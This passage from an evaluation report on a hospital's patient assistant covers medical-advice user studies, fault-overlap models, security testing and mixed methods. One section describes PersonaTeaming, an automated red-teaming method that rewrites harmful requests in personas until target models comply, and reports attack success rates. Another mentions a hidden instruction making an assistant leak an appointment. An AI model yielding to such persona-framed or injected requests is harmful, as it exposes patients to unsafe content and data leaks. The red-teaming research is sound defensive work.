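The table shows two drops. The first is from over 90%, when the models had the whole scenario, to about 70%, when they depended on what people told them. The second is from there to under 34.5% in the participants' final answers. In about half or more of the conversations where a model had named a relevant condition, the participant left it out of their final answer.

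To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. One apparently withheld facts on purpose to test the model.

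The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the person who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever. A doctor would have asked the other person how suddenly the headache began and how bad it was. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

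The second loss arose partly because the models gave people several possibilities and no good way to choose between them. Each conversation included an average of 2.21 conditions suggested by the model, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Two people seem to have relied on how human the model sounded, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

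These losses need different fixes. The hospital could address the first by making the assistant ask questions before it advises. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors have always done this by taking a history. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one in 66 cases. The hospital could address the second by having the assistant give one clear next step instead of a list of conditions.

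### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

The researchers checked two substitutes for human participants. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They picked 236 questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

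The second was simulated patients, which many developers use because they are cheap. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient who had read a scenario and consulted one of the three models. These patients chose the right next step 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

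A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard for people. This one did so only weakly for choosing the next step. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the data showed no sign of a relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and could have missed a moderate relationship. The data rule out simulated patients of this kind as a replacement for people, though a better simulation might be more useful.

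### Limits and later studies

The participants had no symptoms and were paid £2.25 to read about an invented illness. A frightened person might describe a headache more fully or less fully, so it isn't clear whether real patients would do better. However, *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real conversations about health with language models and also found people leaving out context, so the incomplete messages are not just a product of the experiment.

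The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because a written scenario contains every fact the model needs. That doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who started from the same text. The models were also old and general-purpose, and they lacked the instructions a hospital would add.

Newer models have done well when tested without human users. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the format, 79% to 84% of the recommendations were within the range doctors had judged acceptable. But on one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered in its own words and in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. On four emergency cases, 60% of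 the free-text answers told the patient to check or report something that would determine how urgent the case was. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether patients would do that or whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed.

The trial by Kopka and colleagues suggests that giving a system complete information does not guarantee that people will make better decisions. They showed 600 participants a case and a recommendation that ChatGPT or Ada had produced from the full details. With ChatGPT's advice, the share of correct decisions about urgency hardly changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%, while with Ada's it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Because nobody had to describe symptoms, the trial isolates how people use the advice they receive. It took place in March 2024, before the larger study, and participants read results screens instead of talking to the system.

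One closer replication has recently finished and another is under way. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a trial with 6,360 participants, completed in July 2025, that compared DeepSeek with an ordinary search engine. Its results would show whether the finding holds for another model and country. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial, still recruiting, that tests whether a structured interface collects symptoms and explains advice better than a standard chatbot.

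Some evidence already suggests that structure helps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) gave 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and users more often felt prepared. But preparing for an appointment is a safer task than deciding whether to make one, and users gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, before seeing the doctor.

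The exact size of the gap will be uncertain until a trial repeats the experiment with current models. The hospital should still expect a gap, because however capable the model is, patients will have to decide what to tell the assistant and how to interpret its answer.

### What users cannot report

In the visit-preparation study, clinicians rated all three versions similarly high for medical safety, yet users were more satisfied with the structured ones. The difference in satisfaction was real, but the hospital could not have used it to determine which version was safest.

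Patients are particularly bad at noticing plausible errors because people who ask for medical advice usually lack the knowledge to check it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models on accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference. For ChatGPT, the replies that physicians found more accurate and complete were, if anything, harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were small and the laypeople were mostly young, but the hospital would be unwise to replace a doctor's check with patients' ratings. People also tend to like answers that flatter them, which makes high ratings harder to interpret.

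Patients cannot see security flaws for a different reason. A patient who asks about her appointment sees the right date and clinic but not the staff account the assistant used to fetch them. She would probably not know if her own details had already leaked.

Some effects build up too slowly for anyone to notice in a single session. Suppose that over a year, patients with a chronic illness stop ringing the specialist nurse because the assistant answers faster. Each conversation may go well and leave the patient pleased, but the assistant cannot hear breathlessness in a patient's voice, which the nurse could. A four-week diary study would probably be too short to show the change, and patients who stopped ringing gradually might not report it even if asked. The hospital could detect it by introducing the assistant to randomly chosen patients first, as the Sichuan hospital did with its chatbot,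 and comparing their calls and emergency admissions with those of the other patients over the following year.

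## How far different methods find the same faults

A hospital that combines a security assessment with a user study should find faults that either method alone would miss. How many more faults it finds than it would with one method depends on how often both methods miss the same ones.

### A model of missed faults

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) modelled mathematically how far different methods find the same faults. They drew on work on critical software, where several teams write the same program separately so that one version can still work when another fails. Experiments had shown that such versions tend to fail together, because some inputs are difficult for every team. For example, landing an aircraft in violent, shifting wind is harder to program for than level flight in calm air, so if one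 team's version fails there, another's probably will too. Littlewood and colleagues applied the same reasoning to finding faults, since some faults are harder to find than others.

Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular fault, and b the chance that method B misses it. Both chances vary from fault to fault. If the two teams work separately, the chance that both miss a given fault is a × b. Averaged over all faults, this becomes:

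missed by both = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is the average, over all faults, of the product of two differences: the fault's a minus the average a, and its b minus the average b. It is positive when faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other.

If two teams both use method A, the average chance that both miss a fault is the square of the average of a plus the variance of a, where a is the chance that one team misses a given fault. Because variance cannot be negative, a second round of the same method never does better than it would if the two teams' misses were independent, and it does worse unless every fault is equally hard to find.

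Suppose half of the assistant's faults are security flaws and half are misunderstandings by patients. A security assessment misses 10% of the flaws and 90% of the misunderstandings, and a user study does the reverse. Each method misses 50% of all faults, so if rounds failed independently, any two together would miss 25%.

| Combination | Security flaws missed | Misunderstandings missed | All faults missed |
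|---|---|---|---|
| Two security assessments | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 41% |
| Two user studies | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 41% |
| One of each | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 9% |

After one security assessment, a second would cut the share of missed faults only from 50% to 41%, while a user study would cut it to 9%. These figures are 16 points above and below 25% because the variance here is 0.16 and the covariance is −0.16.

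### When a second method adds little

The advantage disappears if both methods have the same blind spot. Suppose that half the faults appear only when patients write in a language other than English, and that the security testers and the user researchers both work almost entirely in English. Each method misses 10% of the faults that appear in English and 90% of the rest. Each still misses 50% on average, but the covariance is now +0.16, and a security assessment combined with a user study misses 41% of the faults, the same as two security assessments. The hospital would gain more by running one of the tests in another language than by adding a new kind of test.

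Even then, mixing did no harm. Using one of each method can never do worse than the average of using each method twice, because (a − b)² is never negative, so a × b never exceeds the midpoint between a² and b². If the hospital has no preference between two security assessments and two user studies, it loses nothing by choosing one of each, and it gains if the methods differ on any fault. Littlewood and colleagues extend this to any number of methods. Evaluators with no reason to prefer one method to another should spread their effort as evenly as possible.

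But evaluators often have a reason to prefer one method. Suppose one method misses 10% of the security flaws and 20% of the misunderstandings, and a much weaker one misses 90% and 80% of them. The covariance between their miss rates is slightly negative, so the methods complement each other a little. Even so, two rounds of the stronger method miss 2.5% of all faults, while one round of each misses 12.5%.

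### An experiment with planted faults

In a real system, nobody can count the faults that every method missed. Littlewood and colleagues therefore used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had planted the faults. Computer science students learned the principles of railway signalling and then trained either to check code or to test a running program. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, both containing eight faults of kinds the researchers had seen at real signalling contractors. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers.

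Some faults were far harder for one group to find than for the other. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another was missed by 19% of the testers but 78% of the checkers. The table shows the average share of faults missed.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
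| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

One of each was the best pair for both programs. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, so methods can be worth combining even when their hard faults overlap somewhat. But the gain over two checks was 4 to 7 percentage points, much smaller than in the invented hospital example. The figures for pairs are also calculated from individual miss rates, assuming that the second person would not know what the first had found. The experiment used 16 faults, student participants and one type of software, so it shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is.

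Littlewood and colleagues also tried to predict results for a new program from the types of fault it might contain. Checkers had missed 70% of the faults involving one way of labelling train routes, and testers had missed 29%. For all other faults, checkers had missed 33% and testers 55%. If a new program had equal numbers of both types, these averages imply that testing twice would be very slightly better than one check and one test, missing 19.2% of the faults rather than 19.4%.

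That result depends on treating all faults of one type as equally hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this makes repeating a method look more effective than it is. When the calculation uses the individual faults instead, two tests miss about 23% and one of each method still misses about 19%. The hospital could make the same mistake by assuming that if one security team finds 70% of flaws, a second will find 70% of the rest. The second team will find fewer if both teams find the same easy flaws.

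### Four techniques on health-record software

Comparisons on real systems can show how far the methods' lists of faults overlap, but not how many faults all the methods miss. Austin's 2011 master's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, draws on his paper with Laurie Williams, "One Technique Is Not Enough". It compares four ways of finding security flaws in two health-record systems. In exploratory testing, people attacked the software by hand, following their instincts. In systematic testing, they followed a written plan of 137 tests. An automated tool attacked the running software, and a static analysis tool scanned its source code for risky patterns.

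In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used two automated attack tools and two static analysis tools, and 62 students did the exploratory testing. The table shows how many flaws each technique found. The first two systems are from Austin's comparison.

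| Technique | Tolven eCHR | OpenEMR | OpenMRS | OpenMRS, found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 0 | 12 | 185 | 157 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 63 | 37 | 11 |
| Automated attack | 22 | 710 | 23 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 50 | 1,321 | 823 | 822 |

The techniques found few of the same flaws. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found in Austin's two systems, exploratory testing found 5, automated attack 5 and systematic testing 6. In OpenMRS, the four techniques found 1,033 different flaws, of which only 30 were found by more than one technique and one by all four. A follow-up to Austin's work, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), added a third health-record system and also concluded that no single technique is enough.

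Most of this separation comes from static analysis. Only one of the 823 flaws it found in OpenMRS was also found by another technique. The techniques that attack the running software overlapped more, and 26 of the 37 flaws found by systematic testing were also found by another technique. Austin also writes that systematic testing caught everything the exploratory testers had found in OpenEMR, but his counts do not quite fit this. The exploratory testers found two flaws that let an attacker tamper with database queries, and systematic testing found only one.

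These studies are good evidence that dropping a technique means losing findings. In OpenMRS, the loss would have ranged from 11 flaws without systematic testing to 822 without static analysis. The studies are much weaker evidence that the techniques complement each other in the model's sense. If two methods each find 5% of a system's faults, independently of each other, they will have only 0.25% of the faults in common, or about one in 39 on their combined list. Two weak methods can therefore produce almost separate lists by chance, without negative covariance.

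A fairer test is whether two methods of different kinds overlap less than two of the same kind, and Elder and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of it. Their two static analysis tools found 598 and 235 flaws, with only 10 in common, so the second tool found almost entirely new flaws, just as a different technique did. One reason is that the tools looked for different types of flaw. One found 58 injection flaws, where software executes an attacker's input as a command, and the other found none. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. Before paying for a second security assessment or a user study, hospital staff should ask which faults each could find.

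### How counting changes the overlap

The overlap also depends on what counts as one fault. OpenEMR sends all its database queries through one piece of code that checks input too loosely. Static analysis reported 984 places that used this code unsafely, and the automated attack reported 214 places where an attacker could tamper with a query. Austin compared the two sets individually and found none in common. If he had counted the loose check as one fault, he would probably have credited both techniques with finding it, and the overlap for this type of flaw would have been nearly complete.

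Elder and colleagues merged reports that pointed to the same flaw, which reduced the 787 correct alerts from their automated attack tools to 23 flaws. They suspect that Austin counted alerts, which would help explain why he reported 710 flaws with this technique in a much smaller system. They cannot confirm this because his study does not give its counting rules.

The most efficient technique also differed between the studies. In Austin's study, automated attack was by far the most efficient, finding 22 flaws per hour in one system and 71 in the other, while exploratory testing found none in the first and 0.4 per hour in the second. In the OpenMRS study, exploratory testing found 2.22 flaws per hour and automated attack found 0.55. The studies also used different tools and testers, so a hospital can't rely on either ranking to decide where to spend its money.

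The hospital would face the same problem when matching findings from different kinds of evaluation. A design reviewer might report that the assistant's calendar account has too much access, a tester might report that a hidden instruction made the assistant reveal an appointment, and a user researcher might report that a patient saw a stranger's name. These could be three faults or one. Staff who match findings by what needs repairing will probably count one, and will see more overlap between the methods than staff who match by what each person observed.

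### People and AI models as usability inspectors

Usability researchers have compared methods since the early 1990s. An early study by Jeffries and colleagues covered four methods: expert review against general principles, checks against software guidelines, tests with users, and cognitive walkthroughs, in which experts work through a task as a new user would. According to Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, many comparisons have followed, mainly of expert inspection and user testing, to find the most cost-effective approach. The two most cost-effective methods may not make the best combination, because the second may add little if it finds the same problems as the first.

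Campos and colleagues looked at how many usability problems human inspectors and AI models find in combination. Four experienced inspectors and two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied the same ten usability principles to 16 screenshots of a prototype that helps staff assess children in intensive care. The researchers then removed false reports and matched those describing the same problem. The inspectors had found 72 different problems between them, Gemini 55 and GPT-4o 52. Together, the inspectors and models had found 127 different problems.

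Gemini and the inspectors both found 20 of the same problems, or 19% of their combined list. Gemini and GPT-4o shared 18, or 20% of theirs. The two AI models differed from each other about as much as Gemini differed from the inspectors. This resembles the result for the two static analysis tools and the evaluator effect in usability tests. The comparison with the inspectors is rough because their list combines the work of four people, while each model worked alone.

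Adding Gemini raised the inspectors' total from 72 problems to 107. Nobody tested how many a few more inspectors would have added, so the study does not show that a model adds more than extra people would. The models were faster, taking seconds per screenshot, while the inspectors spent between 35 minutes and nearly three hours. But about 17% of Gemini's reports and 18% of GPT-4o's were false, compared with 8% of the inspectors', and someone has to check them. Many of the false reports were about missing feedback or input checks, which nobody can judge from a screenshot. Both models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

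The products in all these comparisons were ordinary software, and AI models appeared only as inspectors. An assistant built on a language model differs in that a fault may appear in only one conversation in 50, which makes it hard for both a red teamer and a patient in a user study to trigger. Such faults raise the covariance between those two methods. A design reviewer can notice that the calendar account has too much access without triggering a fault, so design review may complement both methods better than they complement each other. This follows from the statistical model, but the comparisons above did not test it.

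### What the model leaves out

The model treats one round of any method as one unit, whatever it costs. Littlewood and colleagues suggest choosing units so that evaluators would be equally happy with one unit of either method, for example a certain number of test cases or a certain number of an analyst's hours. The hospital in the worked example can also compare methods by price. One security assessment and one user study together miss 9% of all faults, and 17 user studies miss 8.3%. The hospital should therefore spend everything on user studies only if an assessment costs at least 16 times as much as a study. Even this comparison favors user studies too much, because it assumes that each new study has another 10% chance of finding each security flaw. If patients cannot see a flaw, more user studies will not find it.

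The method that finds the most faults may not be the most valuable, because faults differ in severity. In OpenMRS, static analysis found the most flaws, 823, but Elder and colleagues rated only 142 of them as more severe, compared with 165 of the 185 from exploratory testing. One version of Littlewood and colleagues' model weights each fault by how often ordinary use triggers it. This works for crashes but not for attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

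The hospital could instead weight faults by the harm they might do. In the worked example, if security flaws account for 90% of the possible harm, two security assessments miss 9% of it (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 81%), the same as one assessment and one user study. Above 90%, a second assessment is better than a user study. Agreeing on the weights is difficult because the staff would have to compare the harm from a leaked appointment with the harm to a patient who stays at home with a stroke.

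Faults that no method finds are a more serious problem, and evaluators can reliably estimate their number from the overlap only if the methods are independent. Suppose the assistant has 100 faults and two independent methods find 50 each. They will have about 25 in common. The second method found half of the first one's faults, so an evaluator can infer that it found about half of all faults, which gives the correct total of 100. But the security assessment and the user study in the first example would have only 9 faults in common, and the same reasoning would give a total of 278. The two methods with a shared blind spot would have 41 in common, giving a total of 61. They would have found 59 faults between them, so the hospital could wrongly conclude that only 2 were left instead of 41.

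Planting faults avoids this problem only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Similarly, Gekker and colleagues write that it is often unfeasible to define every security threat model in advance, and they recommend revising the models as the work goes on. In Austin's study, two students on a security course later used a mixture of tools and manual testing to find flaws in Tolven eCHR that all four techniques had missed, including one that worked in five different input fields.

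The model also requires a single list of faults, each of which a method either finds or misses. The hospital therefore cannot use it to decide whether it needs two methods that answer different questions, such as a benchmark of how often the assistant judges urgency correctly and a survey of how many patients believe a doctor has read their conversation.

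## Using one method to design the next

The calculations about missed faults assume that two teams work separately and compare their lists at the end. Evaluators can also run methods in sequence, using the results of one to choose what to test with the next.

### Which method comes first

In mixed-methods research, an exploratory sequential design starts with qualitative work, such as interviews, to find out what is worth measuring. The hospital needs this design when it doesn't yet know what patients misunderstand. If it began with a survey asking whether the assistant's replies were clear, patients who had confidently misread a reply would answer yes.

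An explanatory sequential design starts with numbers and then uses qualitative work to explain them. Suppose the hospital's logs show that patients over 75 abandon bookings twice as often as everyone else. The text may be too small for them, or they may prefer to phone. The logs don't show which, but the hospital now knows whom to interview. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for planning and documenting evaluations, gives an example in which twelve journalists compared a new tool for finding angles on a news story with an existing one. The new tool did better on the quantitative measures, and interviews showed where it still failed and how to improve it.

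Schwartz and colleagues propose a three-step sequence in which people who know the setting first describe what matters there. A red team then looks for failures in that setting, and a field test measures how common those failures are in regular use.

### From a broad idea to a number

Turning interview findings into a benchmark requires deciding what to count. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) takes a procedure for this from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured contested ideas such as democracy. Researchers first define a broad concept, then build an instrument to measure it, and finally use the instrument to take measurements. The paper's main example is measuring how much text a system produces that demeans social groups.

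People can mean many things by "demeaning text", so evaluators narrow this broad concept to an explicit definition, a step called systematization. They choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. They also decide how to combine the observations, in this case by counting each pattern and adding up the counts.

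Operationalization turns the definition into a measurement instrument. The evaluators decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will label the text, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot. They then use the instrument to measure a sample of the system's outputs. The sample has to come from a clearly specified population, or nobody will know which outputs the measurements represent.

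Before anyone uses the scores, the evaluators question the choices behind them. A disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The evaluators can also compare their scores with scores for text that is hostile but not ableist. If the scores are almost identical, the instrument may be detecting hostility rather than ableism, which would be a failure of construct validity.

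Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotypes, whose crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A separate written definition lets people who can't evaluate a piece of software dispute what the software should measure.

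Suppose the hospital wants to measure false reassurance. Interviews help define it by showing which phrases patients take as an all-clear. Hazard analysis also helps by identifying replies that are dangerous because of what they leave out, which patients can't report. Red-team transcripts are most useful for instructing and testing the graders. Staff can put some in the grading guidelines as examples and hold back others to see whether the graders catch them. If the red team finds a kind of false reassurance that the definition doesn't cover, staff should change the definition openly, because if a grader stretches it without saying so, old and new scores can't be compared.

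The case for this procedure rests on argument and worked examples. Wallach and colleagues don't report a trial comparing evaluations built with and without it, and they concede that getting the field to adopt it would take a lot of work. The hospital would have little work to do, since it needs only one definition for one product.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used an analysis of real conversations, a user survey and a randomised trial to study whether people become emotionally attached to ChatGPT and whether this harms them (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The analysis and the trial ran in parallel, but both used an instrument that the researchers had built from earlier work.

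This instrument was a set of 25 automatic classifiers. Each uses a language model to judge whether a conversation contains one sign of emotional engagement, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user by a pet name. The researchers based the classifiers on published research and on data such as the results of red teaming GPT-4o, so they followed the exploratory order.

In a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations, most classifiers found their sign 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The main analysis covered more than three million conversations, which no human read. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with heavy users, who had ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users showed every sign more often. But even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English,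 most showed a typical sign rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The survey drew 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations for the researchers to compare with their answers. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more signs of emotional engagement, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never used the website.

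The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, practical or the participant's choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

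*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

This corrects an earlier account of the same trial. Phang and colleagues had written that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But being assigned voice or text may affect how long people use ChatGPT, so researchers who compare only people with similar usage are no longer comparing the groups that random assignment made alike.

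The link between heavy use and harm doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the harm either, because participants chose how much to use it. Those who had less contact with other people at the start went on to use it slightly more. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but had less contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either change would have happened anyway.

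Heavy users showed more signs of attachment on the platform, and in the trial they reported more dependence and less social contact. The trial measured these outcomes with questionnaires, so the agreement between the two studies doesn't depend on the classifiers alone. In both studies, strong emotional engagement was concentrated in a small number of people, so an average over all users would hide them.

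The platform data and the trial pointed to different conclusions about voice, which is the best argument for having done both. When the researchers assigned voice at random, they found no clear sign that talking to ChatGPT makes people more attached to it than typing does, though anyone who saw only the platform data could easily conclude that it does. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. The trial was needed to separate the effect of voice from people's choice to use it, and the platform data to show how differently voice and text users behave when they are free to choose, since the survey could not have shown either.

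Their inference is plausible but not certain. Nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, most used ChatGPT for little more than the required five minutes a day, and many had to discuss assigned topics. Voice may have a stronger effect on people who use it freely for months. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, written jointly with OpenAI, adds that the research covered only English conversations with participants in the United States and excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

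### Personas in red teaming

User researchers often write personas, short portraits of typical users that help designers keep particular people in mind. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personas could also improve automated red teaming. It builds on RainbowPlus, a program that uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests until a target model complies. RainbowPlus varies the type of risk and the style of attack, for example by adding misspellings. PersonaTeaming also gives it a persona for the person making the request.

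The program takes a request from the public HarmBench collection and has GPT-4o invent a persona for it, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. GPT-4o scores how well the new persona and the current one suit the request, and the program keeps whichever scores higher. GPT-4o then rewrites the request from that persona's point of view. After the target model replies, GPT-4o judges whether the reply is unsafe. The researchers also tried four fixed personas they wrote themselves. The table gives averages over six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. A higher variety score means the prompts share fewer words.

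| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented by GPT-4o | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented by GPT-4o | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas clearly helped. Ordinary-user personas are closer to what user researchers mean by the term, but they made almost no difference to the success rate when GPT-4o invented them and slightly lowered it when the researchers did. Their attacks had the most varied wording, though different words don't necessarily reveal different harms. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes an attack more effective, while everyday details make it more varied. A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4o wrote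 the attacks, judged the results and was one of the six targets.

The researchers also had 11 practitioners write their own personas. Participants liked the unexpected directions the program took, and those who kept editing its prompts had more successful attacks than those who wrote more personas. Everyone tried manual red teaming first, then RainbowPlus-style categories, and personas last, so practice may explain part of any improvement. One participant said most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member speaking.

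That is unsurprising, because the personas in the main experiment were written without the user interviews that usually inform a persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies reuse the personas their user researchers already have, which would connect the two methods properly, but they didn't test this. They also advise describing people by their circumstances instead of by group stereotypes. The hospital could base a persona on a patient it interviewed who works nights, writes at four in the morning and avoids phone calls because her children are asleep. It probably wouldn't raise an attack success rate, but it might show the staff what the assistant tells someone who can't phone the clinic.

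### One misunderstanding from interview to field test

Suppose a man tells the hospital's researchers in an interview that he had a painful, swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot. He already had an appointment for Thursday. On Tuesday night he described the leg to the assistant, which replied, "Thank you, I've noted that for your appointment." He waited because he assumed a nurse would read the note and ring him if it was serious, but nobody reads these notes before the appointment.

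The interview shows what he believed but not why the assistant failed to send him for urgent care. The staff therefore run a stress test, describing the same leg symptom to the assistant 100 times as a patient with an appointment and 100 times as a patient without one. The assistant recommends care that day in 96 of the runs without an appointment but only 61 of the runs with one. In most of the other runs with an appointment, it merely notes the symptom. The existing appointment makes the assistant less likely to recommend urgent care, which the patient could not have known.

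The staff change the instructions so that the assistant assesses every new symptom as if the patient had no appointment. It must also say that nobody will read the message before the visit. They then write a benchmark to track the fix, made up of 300 conversations in which a patient with an appointment mentions something new. A reply passes if it gives the right level of urgency and doesn't imply that staff will follow up. Some of the symptoms are trivial, so an assistant that sends everyone to the emergency department would fail. The pass rate rises from 58% to 97%. The developer later updates the model, and the staff find out the same day that the rate has dropped to 88%.

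The benchmark does not measure what patients believe, so the hospital also runs a field test. After a conversation of this kind, it asks patients what they expect to happen next, and corrects anyone who is waiting for a call. Before the repair is finished, 31% of 300 patients expect someone to contact them. After it, 14% of another 300 do, a fall of 17 percentage points, give or take about 7. A randomised comparison would be stronger evidence, but the hospital should not keep giving patients a version it knows to be dangerous.

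The remaining 14% is much higher than one would expect from the benchmark. Now following the explanatory order, the researchers interview some of these 42 patients, and several mention the text message that confirmed their appointment. It is signed "Your care team" and ends "We're here if anything changes." The assistant does not send that message, so no benchmark of its replies would have included it.

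### How errors pass down the chain

Nobody would have written the stress test, the benchmark or the field test question if the researchers had not met the man with the swollen leg. Twelve interviews have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of including at least one person with a misunderstanding that affects 5% of patients.

Using one method to design the next therefore loses some of the benefit of using different methods. Suppose the interviews miss 54% of the misunderstandings and a field test with open questions would miss 50%. If the two were run separately and their misses were independent, together they would miss 27%. But if the field test covers only what the interviews found, together they would miss at least 54%.

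The later results can still look excellent. Suppose the misunderstandings that came up in interviews account for 60% of all cases of false reassurance, and the repair prevents 90% of those and none of the rest. The benchmark and the field test would both show a 90% improvement, while the true figure is 54%. Interviews can easily miss cases if the hospital recruits interviewees from among people who completed a booking. Patients who gave up halfway, perhaps because they could not follow the English, would be missing from the interviews and from every test based on them.

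The ChatGPT research has similar weak points. To save computing time, the researchers first applied five broad classifiers, for example for loneliness or vulnerability, and ran a more specific classifier only if a related broad one had given a positive result. If a broad classifier misses 20% of the relevant conversations, a specific classifier that depends on it alone can find at most 80% of its cases. The researchers used the same classifiers on the trial's conversations, so that analysis could not reveal signs of attachment that the classifiers don't cover. The trial's questionnaires could still detect emotional dependence, but they could not show which of those missing signs went with it. The researchers also assumed that emotional use goes with heavy use when they chose whom to follow over time. Someone who turned to ChatGPT in despair, but only once a week, would probably not have been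 among the heavy users. PersonaTeaming has the same limitation, because every attack starts from a HarmBench request and a fixed list of risks. A persona changes how the program phrases harmful requests more than it changes which harms the program tests for.

Misinterpreting an early finding can do as much damage as leaving it out. If the researcher had labelled the man's story "doesn't recognise symptoms of a clot", the hospital might have written a leaflet about clots and tested whether patients understood it. Patients could have learned every symptom and still waited for a nurse to ring. Staff who design the later tests should read what the patient said as well as the label.

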